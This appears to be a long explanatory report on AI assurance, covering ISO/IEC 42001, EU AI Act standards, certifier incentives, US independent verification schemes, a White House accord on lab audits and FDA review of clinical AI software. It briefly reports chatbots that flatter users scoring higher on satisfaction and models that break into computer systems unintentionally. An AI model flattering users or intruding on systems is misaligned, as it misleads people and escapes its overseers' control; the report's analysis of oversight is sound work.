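ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how organisations in any industry manage AI, much as ISO 13485 does for medical devices. A firm that adopts it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and audits itself. Independent bodies certify firms against the standard. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that it is a management standard and gives no technical specification for any individual system.

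Article 17 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support this requirement and ruled the standard unsuitable, on the grounds that it differs fundamentally from the Act in what it means by risk and in the purpose of the management system. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which for a firm can include missing its own targets. In the AI Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is almost the same definition as in ISO 14971. A firm could therefore manage risks to itself well under ISO/IEC 42001 while paying too little attention to risks to patients.

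### What good process can and cannot replace

A maker can comply with all four standards and still sell an inaccurate model. It could set a low acceptance criterion, or test on large, obvious collapses and record a plausible reason for choosing them. A careful auditor might object, but the standards set no required figure for the auditor to cite.

Autischer and colleagues compared reviewing documents with technical testing on a model that recognises emotions from faces, built for an interactive film. They rebuilt the model and assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which covers a system's technical properties as well as its documentation. The first assessment found too little demographic data to judge fairness. Technical tests then revealed uneven performance, which a review of documents alone could have missed, and the researchers improved the model.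 They assessed their own model on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that an assessment process works better when it requires someone to run the system.

There is a good argument for process standards where failures are rare or slow to appear. A hospital could need centuries to see enough collapsed lungs to judge a model by its results. In such cases, records of careful design, fault tracking and complaint handling are among the best evidence available. Process standards also cover future versions of the software, whereas a test result covers only the version tested. Aviation has long relied on process standards for aircraft software for similar reasons.

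The reply still needs evidence that firms with good processes build safer products, and Littlewood and Strigini showed that a development method's past successes prove little about its next product. The reply also doesn't cover the brochure's 90%. Testers can check that figure on a manageable number of patients, so a certificate for good process is a poor substitute for that test.

### Europe's late standards for the AI Act

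The AI Act leaves much technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021, and the Commission first requested standards from them in 2023. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

The quality management standard is furthest along. Its draft, prEN 18286, was due to enter public enquiry by 10 September 2025 but did so on 30 October, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025). The standards bodies adopted the final text in July 2026. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and made EN 18286 the first harmonised standard under the Act. The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's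 *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not enter enquiry until May 2026.

EN 18286 has changed rather little for buyers so far, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard applies to organisations in every sector and supports Article 17, so a firm that follows it is presumed to have a compliant quality system, but that presumption doesn't cover its model's accuracy. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a firm's competence or resources, but EN 18286 has to be an exception because Article 17 regulates organisations. The standards that support Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, will matter more to a hospital.

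The delay in standards has already changed the law. In late 2025 the Commission proposed applying the rules for high-risk systems only once the necessary standards and other support were available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the high-risk duties, and cites late standards as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than expected. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

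### NIST's part

The United States has no counterpart to this programme. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations. President Biden's executive order on AI gave NIST more work on guidelines, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, as Faveri and colleagues recount. NIST has continued to work on standards, and in 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public comment and offers to standards bodies as a starting point. The topics include documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing AI, which the process standards cover least. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

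### Who writes the rules

Standards committees need people who know how to build the product, and most of them work for companies that sell it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes made public.

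The Commission replied that the work requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts on JTC 21. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the survey results are on the standards bodies' online platform, the membership list omits professional affiliations, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who else took part. The need for expertise is a good reason to include companies, but it does not explain why the public may not know which ones take part.

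Groups outside industry have some influence. A small-business association chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer body ANEC with contributing from the start. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. But the European consumer organisation BEUC argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the standards system is ill-equipped for the risks of AI.

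Access to the texts is a separate complaint. Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, and the German edition of the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs from €149.80. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them, and these now include EN 18286. It maintains that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and can stay confidential, and the court has not ruled on whether they can. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

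## Certifiers, auditors and who checks them

A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 only sets requirements. A hospital that wants to know whether the maker of its X-ray software meets them will usually rely on a certificate. It should then ask what the certifier looked at, and who chose and paid the certifier.

### From application to certificate

An AI maker can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how firms manage AI. Certifiers of management systems generally follow another international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets out a three-year certification cycle.

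The maker applies to a certifier, and the two agree on a scope, meaning the activities, products and offices the certificate will cover. A narrow scope can mislead buyers. The certificate carries the company's name even if the scope covers the team that trains the model but not the office that labels the films, and a hospital will notice the gap only if it reads the scope statement.

The audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the maker's documents, such as its AI policy, risk assessments and internal audit reports, and decide whether the maker is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff and check records to see whether people do what the documents describe. They can't read every record, so they take samples, and small samples can easily miss problems. If the maker has 400 complaint files and mishandled 20 of them, an auditor who reads ten at random has about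 a 60% chance of seeing no mishandled file. Reading 60 files would cut that chance to about 4% but would take six times as long.

The auditors then report their findings. A major nonconformity is a failure that casts doubt on whether the management system works, such as having no risk assessment for the X-ray software. The maker must correct it before receiving the certificate. For a minor nonconformity, such as a missing signature, a credible plan to fix it is enough. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision on certification.

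The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, recent complaints and any earlier findings. The maker needs a full recertification before the three-year certificate expires. If the maker leaves a serious problem uncorrected or refuses a visit, the certifier can suspend the certificate, narrow its scope or withdraw it. Withdrawing a voluntary certificate does not take the software off the market, but the maker loses customers who wanted it certified.

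### How accreditation checks the certifier

An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its assessors examine the certifier's files and procedures and watch the certifier's auditors at work on some visits. The accreditation body repeats these checks periodically and can withdraw the accreditation.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers to work as consultants on the management systems they certify. It also describes a certifier's income from its clients as a threat to impartiality, but it allows these payments and requires certifiers to identify and manage the threat themselves.

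The general standard was written for management systems of every kind, and an experienced factory auditor may know little about training data. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, therefore adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. These bodies must show that their auditors, and the people who review the auditors' work, understand how organisations develop and use AI and what can go wrong. They must also allow enough time for the audit, given the firm's size and what it does with AI. But an auditor can meet all these requirements without running the X-ray software.

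Watching an auditor at work is a flawed check, because auditors are likely to take more care when an assessor is in the room. A better test is for someone else to repeat part of the audit afterwards and compare the results.

### The audited firm chooses and pays

The maker of the X-ray software chooses and pays its certifier and can switch to another one next time, so a certifier that finds too many problems may lose the client.

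*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities then collapsed in value.

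The usual defence of certifiers is that they have a reputation to protect, since a certificate from one known for leniency would be worthless. This restrains them when failures are quick and visible, but less so when a model misses a few more collapsed lungs than it should, because hospitals may never find out.

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire outside auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In 2013 the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published a two-year randomised experiment with 473 of these plants. In the control group, plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the experiment made several changes at once:

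- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to some plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

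Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character.

The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The result also depended on the auditors' readings being checkable, since a second team can put a probe in the same chimney and get roughly the right answer. An audit of a firm's risk management is harder to check, because two auditors can reasonably disagree over whether it is adequate. The claim that the X-ray software flags 90% of collapsed lungs is easier to check, because another laboratory can run the same version on the same films.

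### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, was its notified body, the organisation that assesses a device maker under EU law. It approved PIP's quality system and design file, which specified a medical-grade gel, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

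French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors reported an unusual number of ruptures. Around 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave staff time to hide the industrial gel. During that period it never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

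In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body (the certifier) has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggests that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a failure entitles them to damages.

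National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to suspect PIP. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. French judges disagreed for years, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

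Under the 2017 ruling, a certifier's duty to investigate grows when it sees signs of trouble, so one that checks very little will seldom have to investigate further. EU lawmakers partly closed this gap for medical devices by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

A software maker could commit a similar fraud by submitting one version of a model for assessment and selling another. This would be easier to catch than the wrong gel. The assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the tested files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and a hospital could compare it with the fingerprint of the version on its own server. But someone has to make that comparison, because reviewing the maker's procedures can't replace it.

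### Independent verification organisations

Several US states are considering a newer kind of checker, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a private body that the state approves to assess whether AI systems meet stated safety criteria. Supporters argue that governments lack the technical staff to assess the systems themselves, and that private experts can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law.

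Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, orders a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The act requires the commission to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what the scheme would cost, and to report by 1 November 2026. The original bill would instead have licensed IVOs, according to VPAP's *Va. Information Tech. Agency; artificial intelligence, independent verification organizations* (2026).

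Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a working pilot that takes effect on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031. Kalkar and colleagues date the law's enactment to May 2026, when both chambers passed it, but the governor signed it on 2 June, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The 27 May date in Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) is for SB 5, a separate AI law that is easy to confuse with HB 5222 because it passed with similar language on IVOs.

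The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (HB 5222, 2026) allows the state's Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs. AI companies can choose whether to have a model verified. An IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment setting. The department can remove an IVO if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes the harm that the IVO's programme was supposed to prevent and the programme's methods are at fault. Companies have some incentive to take part because they can use a verification as evidence in certain private lawsuits.

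The law gives IVOs a larger role than checking products against safety standards set by the state, which is how Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, describes the scheme. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Two approved IVOs could therefore hold the same model to different standards, and a company could choose the easier one, as banks shopped for ratings. The law requires IVOs to have policies on independence and conflicts of interest but does not specify who chooses or pays them.

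The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. That is long enough to learn whether companies sign up, but probably not whether verified models cause less harm.

A California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for IVO status but does not oblige any AI company to use an IVO. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to have a yearly audit of how they assess catastrophic risks. The auditors must be financially independent of such developers.

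### How to keep a verifier independent

Kalkar and colleagues propose a much stricter design than Connecticut's. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would assign the IVO and pay it for completing agreed steps, regardless of what it found. IVOs could not sell advice on fixing the problems they had identified. An oversight body would approve each IVO only for particular kinds of work, so an IVO approved to assess AI tutors could not assess cyber-attack capabilities under the same approval. The oversight body would also review a selection of finished evaluations, some picked at random, and could revoke an IVO's status for poor work.

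They would also require the IVO to record its questions and methods before testing, and to limit each finding to the version and use it examined. The IVO could return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company could not pass by withholding records.

The proposal rests on four principles. An IVO supplies evidence, and regulators, courts or buyers decide how to act on it. The bodies that set the rules do not carry out evaluations. Evaluators do not supervise themselves, and whoever pays for an evaluation has no control over its result.

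Three parts of this design (outside assignment, central payment and rechecking) closely resemble what worked in Gujarat, so they have experimental support, though from another industry. The other parts rest mostly on analogies with financial auditing and forensic science. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the necessary institutions do not exist yet, and that the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the staff of the companies they would assess. Random assignment works well when there are many auditors, but helps much less if the available evaluators all know one another and share the same ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues are all affiliated with a foundation for independent AI evaluation, a field that a compulsory fund would enlarge.

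### The audits promised under the White House accord

The largest AI developers are about to hire auditors under a much looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models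 that break into computer systems without anyone intending it.

The auditor therefore examines the company's controls, and could truthfully report that its monitoring works as designed without saying how dangerous its models are. A White House statement of 3 December seems to go further, committing the companies to hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring a model's safety would require testing the model as well as reviewing the controls, and it is not clear which the companies have in mind.

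The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place. The auditors may therefore start work before there is an agreed minimum to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord also repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which each company hires its own auditor. Reporting to an independent board committee makes it harder for managers to hide a bad report, but the committee is still part of the audited company. The voluntary pledges create no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

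Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had separately promised earlier in September to place outside evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to employees'. This should let evaluators see much more than an auditor who reads reports. Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over what the evaluators may publish already threaten the evaluators' independence.

### Does voluntary certification work?

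Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a trusted certificate would let careful companies earn back what they spend on testing, so fewer would aim only for the legal minimum. Outside certification is also harder to abandon quietly than a company's own safety work. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and that Microsoft eliminated a division working on ethics and society. Certifiers can also start work before a legislature agrees on rules.

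The argument depends on buyers who care about what the certificate covers. Hospitals probably do, since they employ specialists and face the consequences of a bad purchase. Consumers may not. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves say that the market rewards speed and user engagement, and that chatbots that tell users what they want to hear score higher on satisfaction. Users who enjoy flattery have little reason to look for a certificate that penalises it.

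A lax certificate can even attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep them out.

A certificate can also be based on the wrong measure, even when the assessors are honest. Autischer and colleagues, for example, assessed their own emotion recognition model against the Fraunhofer catalogue. Their baseline model chose among four emotions and was right 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. That accuracy looked tolerable, but technical tests showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only 27%. The researchers took this as a sign of unreliability. It is more precisely a calibration fault, since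 the model was right about twice as often as its confidence implied.

They retrained the model on better data. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the required minimum of 60%. Average confidence rose to 79%, which they also counted as an improvement. But if that average covers all the model's answers, the new version was overconfident by about ten points, and a hospital would usually prefer an underconfident model.

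The new model passed on both reliability and fairness, although it was right for only 46% of people aged 70 or over. Autischer and colleagues could not find more pictures of older faces, and they reasoned that older people were not the main audience for the interactive film that used the model. They reported the weakness and said it would have to be fixed before the model could be certified for other uses. They also said that passing does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. Their decision is defensible for an art installation. But a care home that bought the same model knowing only that it had passed on fairness would have no reason to expect it to be wrong about most of the residents.

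## How the US Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical models before sale

Firms must obtain FDA review if their software is a medical device of a type that needs authorisation before sale, whereas certification of their AI management is usually voluntary. A lot of hospital software is not legally a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA regulates only a subset of AI applications in health care as devices.

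### When software is a medical device

US law defines a device largely by what its maker intends it to do, such as diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software can therefore be a device even if it never touches a patient. In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes some clinical decision support (software that helps people make decisions about a patient's care). The FDA sets out its reading of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

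1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
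4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The X-ray software fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, even though a radiologist also reads every film. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, but the same software would need review if it also analysed the film. This distinction is easy to apply but only loosely related to risk, since software that picks a drug from typed notes could do as much harm as software that measures a lump on a scan.

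The fourth criterion is hard to apply to machine learning, because a doctor cannot tell from a model's weights why it produced a given output. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how well the software did in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected inputs. A doctor could learn from the maker's description whether the model was tested on similar patients, but not why it picked out a particular patient.

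The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, since the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A sepsis alert seems to fit that description, and the FDA has authorised sepsis tools from Prenosis and Bayesian Health as devices. This is hard to reconcile with the use of Epic's sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals without FDA review.

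### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support, and reissued the new guidance on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that gave a single recommendation failed the third criterion because the FDA expected a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

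The FDA has kept its interpretation, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. This policy is called enforcement discretion. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA would still regulate that software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

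The maker of such a tool does not ask the FDA to review it before sale, so the maker decides whether only one option is appropriate. If the maker is wrong, the FDA may not find out until the tool is in use. The tool is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without Congress acting.

The National Law Review points out that the FDA also removed "time-critical decision making" from the reasons for failing the third criterion, a year after defending its earlier position against a petition. The change has limited effect because urgent decisions still fail the fourth criterion.

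Lawyers disagree about how much the updates change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, whereas JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes a significant shift in the FDA's approach to digital health. The updates matter to makers of single-recommendation tools, who may no longer need FDA review, but they change nothing for the X-ray software.

JD Supra also reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The guidance advised makers to show that a program's output is linked to the condition, that the program processes its inputs correctly, and that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients. Device makers must still validate their devices, but with less FDA advice on how to do it. The FDA's decision-support guidance of 29 January still lists a document with the same title among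 the agency's existing policies and links to the copy published by an international group of regulators.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. General controls, such as registration, truthful labelling and reporting of injuries, apply to all three classes. Class II devices carry moderate risk and may also have to meet special controls, which are extra requirements for a particular type of device. Class III devices carry the highest risk.

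| Route | What the FDA asks | Usual evidence | Share of listed AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Is the device substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale? | A comparison with the earlier device, software and laboratory tests, and sometimes patient data | About 97% |
| De Novo | For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, can general and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness? | Tests of the device itself, often with patient data | About 3%, together with premarket approval |
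| Premarket approval | Is there reasonable assurance that this high-risk device is safe and effective? | Usually clinical trials | See above |

The 97% figure comes from IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), which counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list after its update of 4 September 2026 and puts radiology's share at 76%. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of announcements from its device centre, confirms the date of the update but gives no total. The word "approved" in IntuitionLabs' title is wrong for nearly all of these products, because a 510(k) leads to clearance rather than approval. FDA rules forbid makers from presenting clearance as official approval.

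The De Novo route also creates a new device category, which other makers can later enter through a 510(k). In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Viz.ai software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) places such software in class II with special controls.

The X-ray software would probably belong in this category, which the FDA's *Product Classification* page describes as software that analyses images to help staff prioritise urgent cases. The software is not allowed to remove a case from the reading list or mark a spot on the film. If the maker wanted the software to outline the collapsed lung, it would have to apply under another category. One possible category, medical image analysers, needed premarket approval until the FDA's *Radiology Devices;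 Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved them to class II. Such reclassifications help explain why so few AI devices now go through premarket approval.

### How equivalence passes from one device to the next

In a 510(k), the maker compares its device with a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market through a 510(k), so devices can form a long chain in which each was compared with the one before it.

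Suppose the first product for detecting collapsed lungs had a sensitivity of 95% in a careful study. The FDA judges a second product, with a sensitivity three points lower, close enough to clear. A third maker uses the second product as its predicate, and its own product's sensitivity is another three points lower. After five such steps, sensitivity would be 80%, although no maker had claimed anything false and no reviewer had accepted a large drop. These figures are invented, and the FDA has no general three-point rule.

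Later products can also rely on weaker kinds of evidence. The first maker might run a study on patients, while the second changes only how staff enter data and tests only the software. A third maker might then change the data entry again and cite the second product, which nobody tested on patients.

Special controls limit this problem for triage software. Each maker must describe its algorithms in detail and submit results showing that its own product triages effectively, whatever the predicate's maker did. The test set must include enough cases from important patient groups and types of imaging equipment to give a separate result, with a margin of error, for each. In the invented chain, a reviewer would therefore see the 80% sensitivity as well as the comparison with the previous product. But the special controls set no minimum sensitivity, so the reviewer would have to judge whether 80%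 is enough.

A 2026 dispute gives some evidence of how reviewers use that judgement. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from the 510(k) requirement in certain cases where the maker already held a clearance for a related device. Makers would instead have monitored their products after sale and trained users. The FDA notice announcing the petition lists triage software among the four types. The FDA refused on 1 April, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, and confirmed the refusal in a final order in September, according to 康's *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (2026).

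The agency looked at several years of cleared applications under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. Reviewers had initially put all of them on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had an authorised product of the same general kind, which weakens the case for trusting a firm's next product because of its past success.

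Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less accurate. The FDA replied that a doctor often cannot know at the time whether the software is right. On a screening mammogram, for example, it may take a biopsy to find out whether a flagged spot is cancer.

The holds are good evidence that reviewers check performance data for that type of device, but they do not show how strict the standard is, and the figure covers a single product code. Reviews do not always take long. FDA records show that the agency had Harrison.ai's own triage software, Annalise Enterprise, for 95 days before clearing it in March 2026.

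### What an application for the X-ray software would contain

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the guidance runs to 67 pages and covers a product's whole life, including its user interface, risks and data. The maker of the X-ray software would need to submit roughly the following.

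| Part of the application | For the X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Description | What the AI does, which films it accepts, who sees the flags and how they fit into the emergency department's work |
| User interface and labelling | The screens, the instructions, the measured performance and known weaknesses, such as portable films |
| Risk assessment | Missed collapses and false alarms, and the chance that staff take a missing flag as reassurance |
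| Data | Where the films came from, who labelled them, how the maker kept training and test films apart, and how closely the patients resemble those in US hospitals |
| Model | How the maker built and trained the model and chose its threshold |
| Validation | Sensitivity and specificity with margins of error, overall and by subgroup, and evidence that staff can use the software correctly |
| Monitoring and security | How the maker would detect a fall in performance, and how it protects the model and its data from tampering |
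| Public summary | A short account for buyers of the model, its data and its results |

In an application of this kind, the maker would tell the FDA whose films it had tested on and whether the results held for films taken on portable machines. A hospital would see only what the maker put in the labelling and the public summary.

Subgroups largely determine how many films the maker needs. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% on portable machines to within ten points, the maker needs about 35 portable films that show a collapsed lung. If one collapse in ten appears on a portable film, an unselected test set would need 350 collapses, or 17,500 films at 2% prevalence. The maker would probably search the archives for extra portable films with collapses instead, which is reasonable for measuring sensitivity but not for measuring the share of flags that are right.

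The maker could do most of this with stored films. The application would then show how well the software finds collapsed lungs, but not whether patients get treatment sooner.

The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft, which FDA (2025) said would be the first comprehensive guidance for AI devices "if finalized". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, below the agency's top priorities. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, and the device centre's log lists no final version between late May and 24 September. The FDA did publish final guidance on human factors, also on the B-list, that fiscal year.

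Makers can still follow the draft, and many of its recommendations overlap with binding rules. For triage software, the special controls already require a description of the algorithm and results for important subgroups. Other types of device may have no such rule.

### UpDoc

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is one such device. A doctor sets the patient's insulin plan, including the starting dose, the blood sugar target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing them in or by talking or chatting with the software's UpDoc Agent. A separate clinical service works out the next dose from the doctor's plan.

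The app reached the market through a 510(k) (K253281). The clearance letter and the company's summary, both released by the FDA (2025), show that the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December. The predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA files drug dose calculators under a regulation for calculators that predict normal lung function, so that regulation covers both products. Unlike the rules for triage software, it does not list performance tests that every new device must pass.

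According to its summary, the company tested the software under IEC 62304 and FDA guidance, tested its cyber security, and studied whether patients and health professionals could use it safely. The summary's only sentence on clinical testing is "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "Not applicable".

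The usability studies did involve people, and the FDA concluded from them that users could operate the app without errors that compromised safety. The agency's summary does not give the number of participants or any error rates. The studies did not measure whether patients' blood sugar improved.

There is a reasonable case for accepting this evidence. A doctor writes the treatment plan, and the software follows it by fixed rules. UpDoc may make some changes without a new application, under a change plan cleared with the device, but those changes must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. d-Nav had also been tested in a randomised trial of 181 patients, published in *The Lancet* in 2019, in which average blood sugar fell further among those who used it.

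Unlike d-Nav, UpDoc takes readings by voice or chat, and fixed rules give the wrong dose if they receive the wrong number. Suppose a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records "one fifty". If the doctor's target range is 80 to 130, the true reading is in range but the recorded one is above it, so the software might raise the insulin dose unnecessarily. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. UpDoc reduces this danger by limiting each change to 20% by default. The company may well have tested how often its software mishears numbers, but neither public document gives a figure.

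The two documents also differ on what is new about UpDoc. The FDA's decision summary lists only the types of insulin in its table of differences from d-Nav, and the text below the table adds the plan for future changes. The company's summary names voice and chat, and the way UpDoc handles symptoms, as key differences. Its detailed comparison includes two more that directly affect dosing. D-Nav raises a dose no more than once a week, while a doctor can set UpDoc to raise it every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. D-Nav also has a fixed limit on the size of each change, while a doctor can override UpDoc's 20% limit.

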